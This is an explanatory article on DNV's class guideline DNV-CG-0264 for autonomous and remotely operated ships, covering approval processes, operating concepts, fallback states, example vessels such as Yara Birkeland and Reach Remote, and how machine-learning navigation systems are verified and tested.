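# DNV's class guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships (DNV-CG-0264)

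## What the guideline is and why DNV wrote it

DNV-CG-0264, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, is a guideline for ships on which software or people ashore take over work that a crew on board would normally do. DNV, a Norwegian classification society, first published it in September 2018. Classification societies are private bodies that set technical rules for ships and check ships against them. Shipowners can follow the guideline to show that an unfamiliar kind of ship, such as a ferry with nobody on the bridge, is at least as safe as the conventional ship it replaces. Equipment makers can do the same for a single new system, such as one that avoids collisions automatically.

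The power to let such a ship sail lies with governments, and DNV built the guideline around that fact.

### Who decides whether a ship may sail

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopts conventions that its member states put into their own law. The three that matter most here are the 1974 convention on safety of life at sea (SOLAS), the convention on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers (STCW), and the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG). The flag state, rather than the IMO, is responsible for inspecting and certifying a ship. The flag state is the country where the owner has registered the ship, and it acts through its maritime administration.

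Most administrations delegate much of the checking to classification societies and set out in writing which decisions a society may make on its own. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Instructions to Class* (2017), for example, cover the breakdown of a ship's emergency generator. A society may then accept a temporary exemption from SOLAS and issue a certificate for up to three months without consulting the authority. The conditions include a risk assessment by the owner and a standby generator that restores power automatically after a blackout. Societies also certify ships against their own rules, for a fee.

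DNV GL, as DNV was called between 2013 and 2021, wrote in the summary of a position paper on autonomous ships that the conventions put few obstacles in the way of automation itself. The difficulty starts when an owner wants to reduce the crew, because many rules assume that someone is present.

Rule 5 of COLREG, for example, requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times, as well as by any other means that suit the conditions. Ships use lights and sound signals to show others where they are and what they are doing, and a person on the bridge watches and listens for them. The trade publication MarineLink notes that the rules also treat two ships as in sight of each other only if someone on one could see the other by eye. A ship with cameras and microphones on its mast and nobody on the bridge might detect more than a tired seafarer would. It is unclear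 whether that counts as sight and hearing under Rule 5, and its drafters had little reason to consider the question in 1972. Crews on other ships also have to be able to understand and predict what such a ship will do.

### The legal opening: alternatives and equivalents

An owner who wants to sail such a ship can seek approval under rules that predate the current projects. Many IMO conventions allow an administration to accept an alternative to what a regulation prescribes. The IMO's *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013), usually cited as MSC.1/Circ.1455, set out a common procedure for doing so. The IMO wrote them for novel ship designs in general, and they don't mention autonomy. DNV uses them as the baseline for its own guideline.

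The applicant must demonstrate an equivalent level of safety and can do this in two ways. The first is to compare the new design with existing ones. The applicant states what each essential ship function has to achieve, sets performance criteria, and shows that the new design meets them. For example, the lookout function might have to detect other vessels and their signals early enough to act, and the criteria might be detection distances by day, at night and in fog. The second is to analyse the risk of the new design and compare the result with general criteria for acceptable risk.

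The amount of evidence this takes depends on novelty. The IMO assigns a category from 1 to 4 based on whether the technology is proven, has a limited field history, or is new and unproven, and on whether its application is known or new. Only category 1, proven technology in a known application, counts as conventional. A thermal camera that has aided officers for years would plausibly be in category 2 if it replaced the lookout. Image-recognition software with no record at sea would be in category 4 for the same job. The IMO warns applicants that this route usually takes significantly more calculation and documentation than a standard design.

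The IMO tells administrations to be wary when an applicant replaces a safety measure in the design with an operational or procedural one, and says they should not normally permit it. An owner who leaves out redundant equipment because an operator ashore would deal with a failure can therefore expect the administration to object.

An administration may let a classification society run much of the procedure, but should keep four decisions to itself: whether the design needs a risk analysis, which criteria it must meet, whether to stop the process if the design fails them, and whether to grant final approval. An approval that a society gives on an administration's behalf covers only ships flying that country's flag at the time, so an owner who wants to reflag a remotely operated ship cannot simply carry the approval over.

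The "equivalent" safety standard is awkward to apply to a crew. In DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, Are Jørgensen, who managed the guideline project, observes that people often cause incidents on conventional ships but also keep small incidents from turning into catastrophes. Accident records mostly cover the incidents people cause and rarely include the near misses that an alert officer put right, so nobody has a good figure for the safety that the new system has to equal. DNV GL's position paper set an even higher standard, that technology replacing crew must outperform them.

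### Publication and contents

DNV GL announced the guideline at the start of September 2018; Marine Log's *DNV GL releases class guideline on autonomous ships* (2018) is dated 4 September. The company expected the first commercial autonomous vessels within several years. In its launch statement, *Setting the standards for the future of shipping*, Knut Ørbeck-Nilssen, then head of DNV GL's maritime business, argued that the industry needed robust standards so that new systems could reach the market safely, and called the guideline "a first step". DNV GL gave its reasoning in the position paper, where it proposed that public authorities set goals for such ships and classification societies work out the technical requirements and verification methods. The authorities had not yet set those goals in 2018, and the IMO did not adopt its code for autonomous ships until May 2026.

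According to Maritime Reporter's *Deciphering the Autonomous Vessel Debate* (2018), DNV wrote the first edition to give guidance on safely putting new technology for autonomous or remote control into service, and to recommend a work process for getting approval for concepts that challenge existing regulations or classification rules.

The second edition of DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* appeared in September 2021 and runs to 110 pages. Section 2 contains the main principles of assessment. Section 3 describes two approval processes. Concept qualification is for new ways of operating a ship that call the statutory minimum crew into question, and system qualification is for developers who want DNV to verify what their technology can do. The remaining sections give technical guidance. Section 4 covers remote control of navigation, Section 5 covers remote control of engineering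 functions (the machinery), Section 6 covers the remote control centre from which people monitor or steer the ship, and Section 7 covers communications, especially the link between the centre and the ship.

The guideline has drawn some criticism for how it treats the remote control centre. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center note that existing approaches, including DNV's guideline, focus on the ship and treat remote control as one of its functions. The safety of the centre then becomes part of each ship's own hazard analysis. They would rather collect the hazards of a generic centre once, in a database, and reuse them for each new pairing of ship and centre. That would matter most to an operator who plans to run many different ships from one room.

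The 2021 edition is almost certainly not the latest, although the standards catalogue GlobalSpec still labels it the most current. Neurohr and colleagues cite a 2024 edition, and DNV describes an updated guideline as the baseline for its class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships (AROS). These notations are labels in a ship's class certificate, which DNV has offered since January 2025. DNV says the update reflects changes in the industry since 2018 and lessons from its projects. The updated guideline's list of contents also goes beyond the 2021 plan by treating safety functions, operations functions, modes of operation and locations of control as separate subjects. There is no sign of a newer edition. DNV's highlights of the July 2026 rules (DNV, 2026) mention no change to the guideline, but they cover only a selection from 92 documents.

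### The four operating concepts of 2021

On conventional ships, officers work in shifts called watches. During each watch, one officer is in charge of navigation and another is in charge of the machinery. The 2021 edition of the guideline defines its operating concepts by how these two roles change.

| Operating concept | Who is in charge of the watch | Whose work on board it takes over | Crew on board to help with that work |
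|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-supported navigational watch | Officer on the bridge, with advanced decision support | Possibly the lookout's | Yes |
| Remote navigational watch | Staff in a remote control centre | The navigation officer's | No |
| Remote engineering watch assisted by personnel on board | Staff in a remote control centre | The engineering officer's | Yes, for defined tasks |
| Remote engineering watch | Staff in a remote control centre | The engineering officer's | No |

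The decision-supported watch is the least radical of these. An owner may choose it so that technology can do the lookout's job, or to make the officer's work safer and easier. The officer stays in charge either way. In a remote navigational watch, the officer's tasks, duties and responsibilities all move ashore, and DNV assumes that nobody on board can help with navigation or radio communication. Engineers could still be on board, since the concept concerns only the bridge.

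For engineering, the guideline includes a partly remote concept, in which people on board carry out certain tasks for the engineer ashore. It has no equivalent for navigation, so a ship whose navigator works ashore while a deckhand keeps watch from the bow does not exactly match any of the four concepts.

Every operating concept in the 2021 edition leaves a person in charge, on the bridge or ashore. DNV relates these concepts to the IMO's four degrees of autonomy, the last of which is the fully autonomous ship, but the edition has no operating concept for a ship that nobody is watching. A supplier could still ask DNV to verify a system that steers by itself. The later edition covers modes of operation in general, and the AROS notations based on it include modes up to full autonomy.

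### Why cyber security and software testing get special weight

DNV GL singled out these two subjects at the launch because autonomous and remotely operated ships depend heavily on software and communications. On a conventional ship, an officer who distrusts a display can look out of the window and take the wheel. When the officer is ashore, the display data and the commands travel over the same network, and an intruder who controls it may be able to falsify the display and issue commands.

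DNV GL therefore included cyber security in the risk analysis of both approval processes, so it applies to whole ships and single systems. The analysis must cover network components, servers and operator stations as well as the control system itself. DNV GL also asks for several layers of defence where possible, so that one breach does not expose everything.

Software poses a different problem because its faults are hard to find. A surveyor can measure the thickness of a steel plate but learns much less from reading a control program, where an error may appear only when a certain pattern of traffic coincides with a failed sensor. DNV GL wants evidence from both a well-established development process and tests of the finished product by more than one method. The Motorship's *DNV GL issues remote operation guidance* describes one such method, in which engineers test a simulated "digital cousin"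 of the real system quickly and without danger to people or equipment. The value of such a test depends on how closely the simulation matches the ship and the sea around it.

### What the guideline can oblige anyone to do

DNV-CG-0264 is not binding on its own. A class guideline is a recommended method and ranks below the society's rules. In another guideline of the same series, on measuring the thickness of ships' steel with ultrasound, DNV GL wrote that the classification rules prevail wherever they differ from the guideline, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry.

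The guideline also does not bind flag states. DNV writes that it can be used to evaluate autonomous vessels "in agreement with the Flag States", and describes itself as a third-party verifier that supports both the administration and the applicant. An administration can set different or additional requirements. Norway's administration, for example, has published its own guidance for ships that sail partly or wholly without crew. DNV says that any concept that challenges statutory regulations needs the administration's explicit approval. The flag state may not be involved with small craft, in which case DNV helps the owner compare the boat with others of the same size and use.

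A supplier can use the guideline to obtain an approval in principle, a statement that a design is feasible and that no major obstacle to its approval has been found. This statement does not give permission to operate. The IMO similarly cautions that the preliminary approvals administrations give under its circular do not imply that final approval will follow.

The guideline gains practical force when an authority relies on it. A flag state may accept DNV's process as the way to show equivalent safety for a particular ship, and the owner must then follow it or negotiate another. An owner who wants an AROS notation also has good reason to comply, since Jørgensen describes the guideline's qualification processes as central to obtaining one.

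## How a whole ship is assessed, and the ships connected with the guideline

An owner who wants to run a new kind of ship goes through concept qualification, in which DNV assesses the ship together with the way it will operate. The owner or operator usually submits the documents, which DNV lists as the concept of operations, the philosophies for safety, design and maintenance, the strategies for verification and validation, and the test reports. DNV reviews them, and the flag administration decides. DNV also examines the ship's technologies through system qualification, so one unproven component from a supplier can delay the whole ship.

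### The concept of operations

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) compares DNV GL's guideline with those of four other classification societies and with Norway's national circular. Under DNV GL's guideline, the owner starts by describing what the ship will do. DNV GL requires this description, called the concept of operations, as part of the preliminary design. It has to cover the environmental conditions, the operating area, the ship's functions, and how people and automation share responsibility for those functions.

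The 2018 edition of the guideline had a scale for that division of work, and DNV GL reproduced the scale in a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA).

| Level | Who carries out the function |
|---|---|
| M | A person, manually |
| DS | A person, with decision support from the system |
| DSE | The system, after a person has confirmed the action |
| SC | The system, but a person can override it |
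| A | The system, normally with no chance for a person to intervene |

The levels apply to functions, so a ship as a whole has no level. DNV GL also split each function into detection, analysis, planning and action, which can be automated to different degrees. On a remotely operated ferry, for example, software might detect a kayak by itself while an operator ashore decides whether to turn. If the owner does not specify who makes that decision, DNV has nothing definite to analyse and the project cannot move past its first document.

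Rødseth and colleagues point out that approving a ship for one area and one set of operations makes it hard to move the ship or sell it to another operator, and either may require a costly new approval. Norway's circular requires an updated concept of operations whenever the area changes, but the French society Bureau Veritas does not normally require the specific area to be stated. Rødseth and colleagues would approve a ship for an "operational envelope", a description of the conditions it can handle and of who is responsible in each, wherever those conditions occur. This would suit owners who trade in many places, but it requires describing what makes a waterway difficult without naming the waterway, a problem that local approval avoids.

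### Philosophies and risk analysis

A philosophy here is a document that sets out the principles the designers will follow. DNV's usual order of preference for safety is to remove a hazard, then to prevent it from causing a failure, then to detect and control the failure, and finally to limit the damage and respond to the emergency. The design philosophy covers matters such as which systems need a backup and whether the same cause could make both a system and its backup fail.

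Maintenance is harder to automate than navigation. In its report for EMSA, DNV GL described inspection and repair as largely manual and partly unpredictable, which makes them poor candidates for automation. A ship with few or no people on board may need more backup equipment, closer monitoring and a different maintenance plan. DNV GL's guideline accordingly proposes systems that monitor the condition of the machinery and raise an alarm when something unexpected happens. Rødseth and colleagues found less guidance in it on documenting how each function copes when the ship's own equipment is degraded, for instance after the loss of one sensor. DNV reviews all three philosophies. An owner who plans ten-day voyages without crew on a ship whose engine needs daily attention would have to change either the voyage plan or the engine.

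The risk analysis tests these principles against particular failures. DNV GL's study for EMSA on remotely controlled ships (2020) used hazard identification, in which specialists list what could go wrong, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Engineers usually calculate risk as probability times consequence, which works for a pump with a known failure rate but much less well for software. In EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021), DNV abandoned this definition for a risk assessment tool it was developing for the agency, because it expected many failures to originate in software and their probability is hard to predict. The tool instead combines the severity of the worst outcome with the effectiveness of the measures against it. If a ship loses its steering close to shore,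 the analyst assumes that it runs aground, even though it might often drift clear.

The tool is separate from the guideline, but applicants under the guideline face the same difficulty. Leaving out probability also prevents an analyst from comparing the result with accident statistics for conventional ships, because those statistics are frequencies. DNV compared its proposed limits for acceptable risk with those in other safety standards, including some from other industries. Whether a ship is as safe as a conventional one then depends heavily on how well the assessors judge its safeguards.

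DNV reviews the owner's analysis. If a severe outcome has only weak safeguards against it, the owner has to revise the design or choose a more modest concept of operations. The administration can end the process if the design still fails its criteria.

### Tests and the flag state's decision

Verification checks that the ship meets its specification, and validation checks that a ship built to that specification can do its job safely. The owner submits a strategy for both, and later the test reports. DNV reviews the strategy as well as the results. Successful trials in calm water, for example, are little use for a ship that will operate in winter, and it is cheaper to find this problem in the strategy than after the tests. If a test fails, the owner can repair the fault and repeat the test, lower the wind limit, or keep people on board for the part of the job that failed.

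The administration can ask for more evidence than DNV did, or allow operation only under certain conditions. It may also follow the tests. Chapter 6 of the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* now contains its own approval process.

### When a crewless ship loses its link to shore

Every concept needs to specify what the ship does when it can no longer operate normally. DNV calls this fallback state a "minimum risk condition". The 2021 EMSA report defines it as a "temporary as-safe-as-possible state", which the ship enters when carrying on would take it outside the conditions in which it can operate safely. In another DNV GL study for EMSA, analysts recorded for each automated function where normal operation ends, where an abnormal state begins, and when the ship must enter a minimum risk condition. They did this for a short-route passenger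 ship, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship.

Suppose a crewless cargo ship is moving at 6 knots along a channel 150 metres wide. The next bend is 900 metres ahead, just under five minutes away. The ship's software can follow the straight stretch by itself, but an operator ashore has to take it round the bend.

Rødseth and colleagues give a condition that helps here. They call the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe T_DL, and the longest time an operator needs to get to the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act T_MR. Operation is safe when

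T_DL > T_MR.

While the link works, the operator needs about one minute and the software can manage for almost five, so the condition is easily met. If the link fails, nobody ashore can act until it returns, so T_MR has no upper limit. During that time, a remotely controlled ship has to be fully autonomous, and its software has to bring it within five minutes into a state that it can hold for as long as necessary.

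A gap of a few seconds should not trigger any of this. DNV calls an event "anticipated" if the ship can deal with it and continue as normal, and switching to a second radio link would count. If the second link is dead as well, the ship has three plausible options:

- It can stop and hold its position with its thrusters. This uses power, and a strong crosswind or current may push the ship onto the bank anyway.
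- It can anchor. In a channel this narrow it may swing across the path of other ships, and there may be cables on the bottom.
- It can continue slowly to a wider basin beyond the bend and wait there. It then has to take the bend and avoid oncoming traffic without help, which is exactly what the owner had reserved for the operator.

None of these is good enough in every part of the channel, so the ship needs more than one fallback state and a rule for choosing between them. The owner could also change the concept of operations so that the ship enters only when both links work and the channel is clear, or has a tug with it. In every case, the ship must show other vessels that it is in difficulty, and staff ashore must be able to alert the local traffic service without relying on the ship. Someone then has to recover the ship, because the fallback state is only temporary.

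The second link also needs scrutiny, because DNV counts a safeguard as independent only if the cause of the original failure cannot disable it. Kongsberg, the Norwegian technology group, reports that the uncrewed survey vessel Reach Remote 1 occasionally had connection trouble because seagulls were nesting on its Starlink antennas. An identical antenna next to the first would not have been independent, because gulls would have been just as likely to nest on it.

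### ReVolt and Yara Birkeland

Two well-known projects are older than the guideline. One is ReVolt, DNV GL's own ship concept, published in 2014. It was an uncrewed, battery-powered coastal container ship, 60 metres long, with room for 100 standard containers. A 3,000 kWh battery was to give it a range of about 100 nautical miles at an average speed of 6 knots. With no crew, the ship needed no accommodation or bridge, which left more space for cargo. DNV GL estimated that it could save up to 34 million US dollars over a 30-year life compared with a diesel ship.

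DNV GL had a 1:20 scale model of ReVolt built, about three metres long, but did not build the ship at full size. It used the model with students and researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology to test autonomous control, including how well the model held its position. Such a model is a cheap way to test control software on real water, but it provides no evidence about how a full-size ship would perform after a machinery failure during a voyage.

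Yara Birkeland got much further. In 2017 the fertiliser company Yara and Kongsberg published what Rødseth and colleagues call the first commercial contract to build an autonomous ship. Yara Birkeland is an 80-metre electric container ship for the short run between Yara's plant at Herøya and the port of Brevik in southern Norway. The original plan was to sail with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously in 2020. The shipyard Vard delivered the ship in November 2020, and it entered commercial service in spring 2022, still with a crew. It is unclear how many people it carries in 2026.

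DNV classed Yara Birkeland, but ordinary class covers such things as the hull and machinery and does not permit the ship to sail without a crew. The Norwegian Maritime Authority decides whether it may do so.

Any influence of ReVolt or Yara Birkeland on the guideline is undocumented, though DNV GL presumably learned something from ReVolt that was useful four years later, and Yara Birkeland was the obvious ship to have in mind in 2018. DNV's *SMM 2024* (2024), an announcement from the Hamburg shipping fair, credits the updated guideline to knowledge from "real-life projects" and mentions neither ship. DNV also says that the vessels it has verified since 2018 range from 7 to 78 metres, which would narrowly exclude Yara Birkeland. Any influence of the guideline on the two ships is also undocumented, and it cannot have shaped the original plans for either.

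### Ocean Infinity's Armada vessels

The 78-metre ships in DNV's range are almost certainly the Armada 78 class of Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company that surveys the seabed and inspects and repairs equipment on it. In September 2024 DNV gave the company what it called the first fleet-wide statement of compliance with DNV-CG-0264. Ocean News' *Ocean Infinity Receives Statement of Compliance from DNV for Remote Vessel Operations* lists two statements and a separate acknowledgement. One statement covers the operating concept for the whole Armada 78 fleet, and the other covers Armada 78 03, the first ship to complete the upgrade and verification. Two more ships were then in final tests. A fleet can therefore share one operating concept, but each ship still has to be verified against it.

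Singapore's maritime authority gave the acknowledgement on an interim basis. It allows navigators and engineers in a centre ashore to support the crews on board and reduce their workload, anywhere in the world. The crews stay on board, which may explain the worldwide scope. That scope would be surprising for a ship that depended on its link to shore.

Ocean Infinity's concept goes less far than the remote watches in the 2021 edition of the guideline, where responsibility itself moves ashore. Jarle Coll Blomhoff of DNV said the statement covers the first phase of the company's plans, and that full autonomous and remote operation is the later aim.

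The ships have small crews by design. Ocean Infinity (2023) calls the Armada 78 "lean crewed", with room for up to sixteen people, including those who run the survey equipment. Operators ashore can also launch and recover underwater equipment through an opening in the hull. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026), an Ocean Infinity executive still describes the company's large survey operations as lean-crewed, two years after the statement. Much of the work that Haagensen says has moved ashore is survey work, such as controlling the equipment and watching for marine mammals. The company also runs uncrewed vessels for coastal surveillance in the Middle East, but Haagensen does not connect them with the guideline.

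### Reach Remote

The clearest case of an uncrewed ship with DNV's support is Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that the Norwegian company Reach Subsea uses for surveys and other underwater work. The company moved people away from the vessel in stages. Kongsberg's *Delivers first REACH REMOTE USV* says that DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversaw the sea trials. In September 2024, operators were still controlling the vessel from a mothership. Ocean News' *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Operations Without Supporting Vessel* reports that operations began in April 2025 with a support vessel close by, so that people could watch it directly.

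In October 2025 the authority issued a permit to operate without the support vessel. Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025) credits DNV with technical validation and describes the permit as the start of the final phase towards full certification, so the ship was in commercial use before it was fully certified. Bjørg Mathisen Døving, who helps run the programme at Reach Subsea, called removing the support vessel "a hard-fought victory" and told Kongsberg that the authority had required extensive reports and risk assessments.

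During the months with a support vessel, the company could directly compare what operators saw on their screens with what people saw on the water, which few applicants can do. Its chief operating officer, Inge Grutle, said they had proved that safety and awareness of the surroundings were equivalent to or better than on crewed vessels, and that the permit validated this. The permit shows that the authority was satisfied, but without the assessment itself, outsiders cannot tell how large the margin was or which situations the comparison included.

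A second vessel, Reach Remote 2, went to Australia, where Norwegian approval was not enough. Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters* reports that the Australian Maritime Safety Authority issued a certificate of operation and a certificate of survey covering both the vessel and the remote operations centre, while DNV issued a certificate of class. *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the two vessels were sailing uncrewed in the North Sea and in Australian waters.

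The announcements of these approvals do not mention DNV-CG-0264. DNV presents the guideline as its method for such projects, so it probably used it, but only Ocean Infinity has a published statement of compliance. Reach Remote is a weak precedent for large ships. In its 2021 work for EMSA, DNV counted 47 autonomous and remotely operated projects. It left the eight uncrewed surface vessels out of its test cases because they were small and simple compared with the conventional ships that administrations and classification societies regulate.

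## How a navigation system that uses machine learning is assessed

The supplier of a single technology, such as automatic collision avoidance, goes through system qualification, which DNV called technology qualification in 2018. The supplier defines what the system does and the conditions it should work in, looks for ways it could fail, sets criteria for acceptable performance, tests the system against them, and documents the results so that DNV can verify them. This process suits software that engineers have written line by line, but nearly every step is harder for a neural network because it gets its behaviour from training examples.

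### Defining the function

EMSA's review of class guidelines reproduces the 2018 edition's definitions of the four parts of a function. Detection means gathering information through sensors or human senses. Analysis turns that information into an understanding of the situation. Planning determines what has to change, such as course or speed, and action carries out the change.

Each part can have its own level on the guideline's scale from M (manual) to A (autonomous). *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) reports that the 2021 edition also has five levels for navigation functions. The last column below shows how a supplier might apply the scale to an imaginary ferry with an operator ashore.

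| Part | Typical work | Possible use of machine learning | Level on the imaginary ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finding ships, buoys and small boats | Recognising objects in camera images | A |
| Analysis | Working out which of them the ferry might hit | Predicting where other ships will go | SC (a person can override) |
| Planning | Choosing a new course or speed | Choosing the manoeuvre | DSE (a person has to confirm) |
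| Action | Moving the rudder and adjusting the engines | Rarely needed | SC |

The ferry turns only after the operator confirms the software's proposal, but this safeguard does not cover missed detections. If the cameras miss a rowing boat, the software proposes no turn and the operator has nothing to confirm.

Rødseth and Wennersberg object to such scales of autonomy, arguing that a system either is or isn't autonomous under given conditions. Their example is an ordinary autopilot, which always works the same way. The crew can leave it alone while the sea ahead is clear for long enough, but must watch it constantly among obstacles.

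On this view, the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to work) matters more than the level. For a camera system, it might specify light, visibility, sea state and the kinds of object the system must recognise.

### Where machine learning enters

*Charting Regulatory Frameworks for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship Testing* (Ringbom, Viljanen and colleagues, 2020), a report for Finland's transport ministry, concludes that automating the visual lookout requires machine learning. No rule-based method recognises objects in images with comparable accuracy.

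Ringbom and colleagues do not think planning strictly needs machine learning. Conventional software can assign every obstacle a penalty and search for the path with the lowest total penalty, with extra rules to keep the ship within COLREG. A trained model could also predict other ships' movements from the positions that ships have broadcast in the past. Because nobody can guarantee the accuracy of these predictions, Ringbom and colleagues suggest using them only to make the ship more cautious.

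Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms*, are more optimistic about learned manoeuvres. Machine learning tends to do well where a full specification is difficult or impossible to write, and they consider COLREG such a case. They conjecture that machine learning can outperform conventional planning, though most of the 132 papers they surveyed still used optimisation. Without a full specification, a learned planner is also hard to approve, because an assessor has no complete list of correct answers to check it against.

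An assessor cannot tell from reading a neural network's code whether the network will recognise a buoy against a low sun. The code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, and the network's response to a picture of a buoy depends on values set during training.

Mathematical analysis sometimes helps with assessment. Porres and colleagues cite a study which found that a neural network for preventing collisions between uncrewed aircraft violated several logical requirements. However, *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) describes formal methods as poorly suited to systems as complex as whole autonomous vessels.

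### What the guideline says about machine learning

The guideline seems to have contained little specific advice on assessing such systems, at least until 2021. The 2018 definitions of the five levels concern who decides and who acts, and they apply equally to programmed and trained software.

*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) counts the 2021 edition among guidelines that do not address AI in detail. It reports no provision in that edition on training data or on systems that keep learning in service. DNV had a separate document on data-driven models, DNV-RP-0510, but the paper found that it was not linked to the approval of AI on autonomous ships. Suppliers therefore had to verify a trained model's performance without specific instructions for doing so. The paper predates the updated edition on which DNV bases its AROS notations, so it does not cover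 that edition's requirements.

### Finding failure modes and setting criteria

Many failures of a trained system come from its data. Murray and colleagues list wrong labels, datasets with many examples of a few kinds of object and few of the rest, and a shortage of public maritime datasets for comparing models. Developers often pay large numbers of online workers to label images, and Ringbom and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen person may not be able to tell one navigation mark from another.

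*Assuring Safe Implementation of Decision Support Functionality based on Data-driven Methods* (2020) argues that rules can only partly specify object detection, so assessors should also check whether the training data cover the relevant situations. It applies this argument to crewed ships too, because an officer may misunderstand or misuse a system that only gives advice.

Other failures come from the surroundings. Cameras may provide little useful information in dense fog, and ice or dirt can cover the lens. A second satellite receiver protects against a broken receiver but not against jamming, which affects both, so the supplier needs a different kind of sensor to protect against jamming.

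Acceptance criteria have to be precise enough to test. Ringbom and colleagues give an example in which a camera system must detect a ship 300 metres long and 30 metres wide at a distance of 1,000 metres. It must do so with a probability above 99%, and with less than a 1% probability of a false detection. Their example also defines a successful detection. The software draws a rectangle around the object, and testers compare it with the correct one:

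overlap score = area that both rectangles share / total area that they cover together.

The score has to exceed 0.8. A rectangle of the right size that is shifted sideways by 12% of its width scores 0.88/1.12, or about 0.79, and fails. The warning would still have been useful to an officer, so a low score does not always mean the system is dangerous.

Developers also set the minimum confidence score at which the software reports an object. A low threshold makes the ship swerve for things that aren't there, and a high one can make it fail to avoid a real hazard.

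The overall standard in DNV GL's 2018 guideline is more contentious. It says that person and machine together should perform each part of the function at least as well as the conventional arrangement. Ringbom and colleagues expect human-equivalent standards to be counterproductive, because people and machines have different strengths and there may be no useful measure of how well crews perform. DNV GL's standard avoids part of this objection by assessing person and machine together, but applying it still requires measuring how well a conventional lookout performs.

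### Why COLREG is hard to test

COLREG relies on the judgement of trained seafarers. It refers to a "safe speed" and the "ordinary practice of seamen" without giving numbers for either. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the second ship normally keeps its course and speed. But the second ship must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision by its own action. That moment depends on how both ships handle, and two experienced officers could disagree about when it comes.

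When three ships meet, the rules can conflict. A ship may have to give way to one on its starboard side while holding its course for one on its port side. Murray and colleagues note that the rules on manoeuvres generally cover only two ships at a time and leave the rest to good seamanship. They conclude that, without changes to COLREG, no automated system can handle every encounter with complete certainty.

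DNV's researchers have tried to turn the rules into something a computer can check. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a notation for exact statements about how quantities change over time. As a simple illustration, take the requirement that a ship always stay at least 0.5 nautical miles from another. If d(t) is the distance between them at time t, the score for an encounter is

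ρ = the smallest value of d(t) − 0.5.

The computer scores each encounter by subtracting 0.5 miles from the closest distance between the ships. A closest distance of 0.7 miles scores +0.2 and passes, while 0.4 miles scores −0.1 and fails. The computer can mark thousands of encounters this way, but somebody had to choose the 0.5-mile limit, which is not in COLREG.

### How much testing would be enough

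These figures are an illustration, not a DNV requirement. Two ships approach head-on at 15 and 12 knots, so they close at 27 knots. If the software first detects the other ship at 3 nautical miles, the ships would meet in 3/27 of an hour, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a remote control centre could very likely take over safely in less than a minute. For a crew asleep on board they suggest 20 minutes, during which these ships would come 9 miles closer together. Detection at 3 miles therefore leaves time to alert the operator on shore but not to wake the crew. If the system detected the other ship only at 1,000 metres, 72 seconds would remain.

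Now suppose the supplier wants to show that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such encounters. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of n independent encounters without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

A ship with ten relevant encounters a day would need more than eight years to collect the required number, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. The encounters must also be independent and representative. For example, meeting the same ferry every morning in good weather adds much less evidence than the same number of varied encounters.

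Ringbom and colleagues recommend real-world tests as one layer of evidence, but warn that tests in difficult traffic and weather are slow, expensive and risky. They also think repeating sea trials for every software update is not feasible. Suppliers can collect evidence faster by running new software on many ships at once while the existing system or crew stays in control.

### Simulation, and whether to trust the simulator

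A simulator can run many encounters at once. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023), among them the guideline's project manager, Are Jørgensen, expect simulation to be important in documenting safety and compliance with COLREG.

Porres and colleagues surveyed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found testing on a far smaller scale than 30,000 encounters. Of these papers, 86 tested an algorithm in simulation, with 1 to 12 scenarios each. Three used a real or model boat, and the rest reported no verification or validation. Only 48% of the papers set out to comply with COLREG.

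Porres and colleagues proposed searching for difficult scenarios automatically. A neural network selects starting positions and speeds that it predicts will cause trouble, the simulator runs them, and the results train the network to improve its predictions. The researchers created 6,000 scenarios to test a collision-avoidance algorithm that had learned by trial and error. Most of the scenarios the method selected were challenging. The method is good for finding faults, but it cannot by itself provide the failure rate in the illustration above, because the scenarios are deliberately unlike ordinary traffic.

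In *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (2020), Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues built a prototype that connects a navigation system to a simulator, generates scenarios and automatically assesses compliance with COLREG. They worked with system manufacturers and the Norwegian defence research institute FFI. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) adds a statistical model to this approach. The model uses the encounters already simulated to estimate the scores of untested ones and how uncertain each estimate is. Testers can then concentrate on encounters where the estimate is low or very uncertain.

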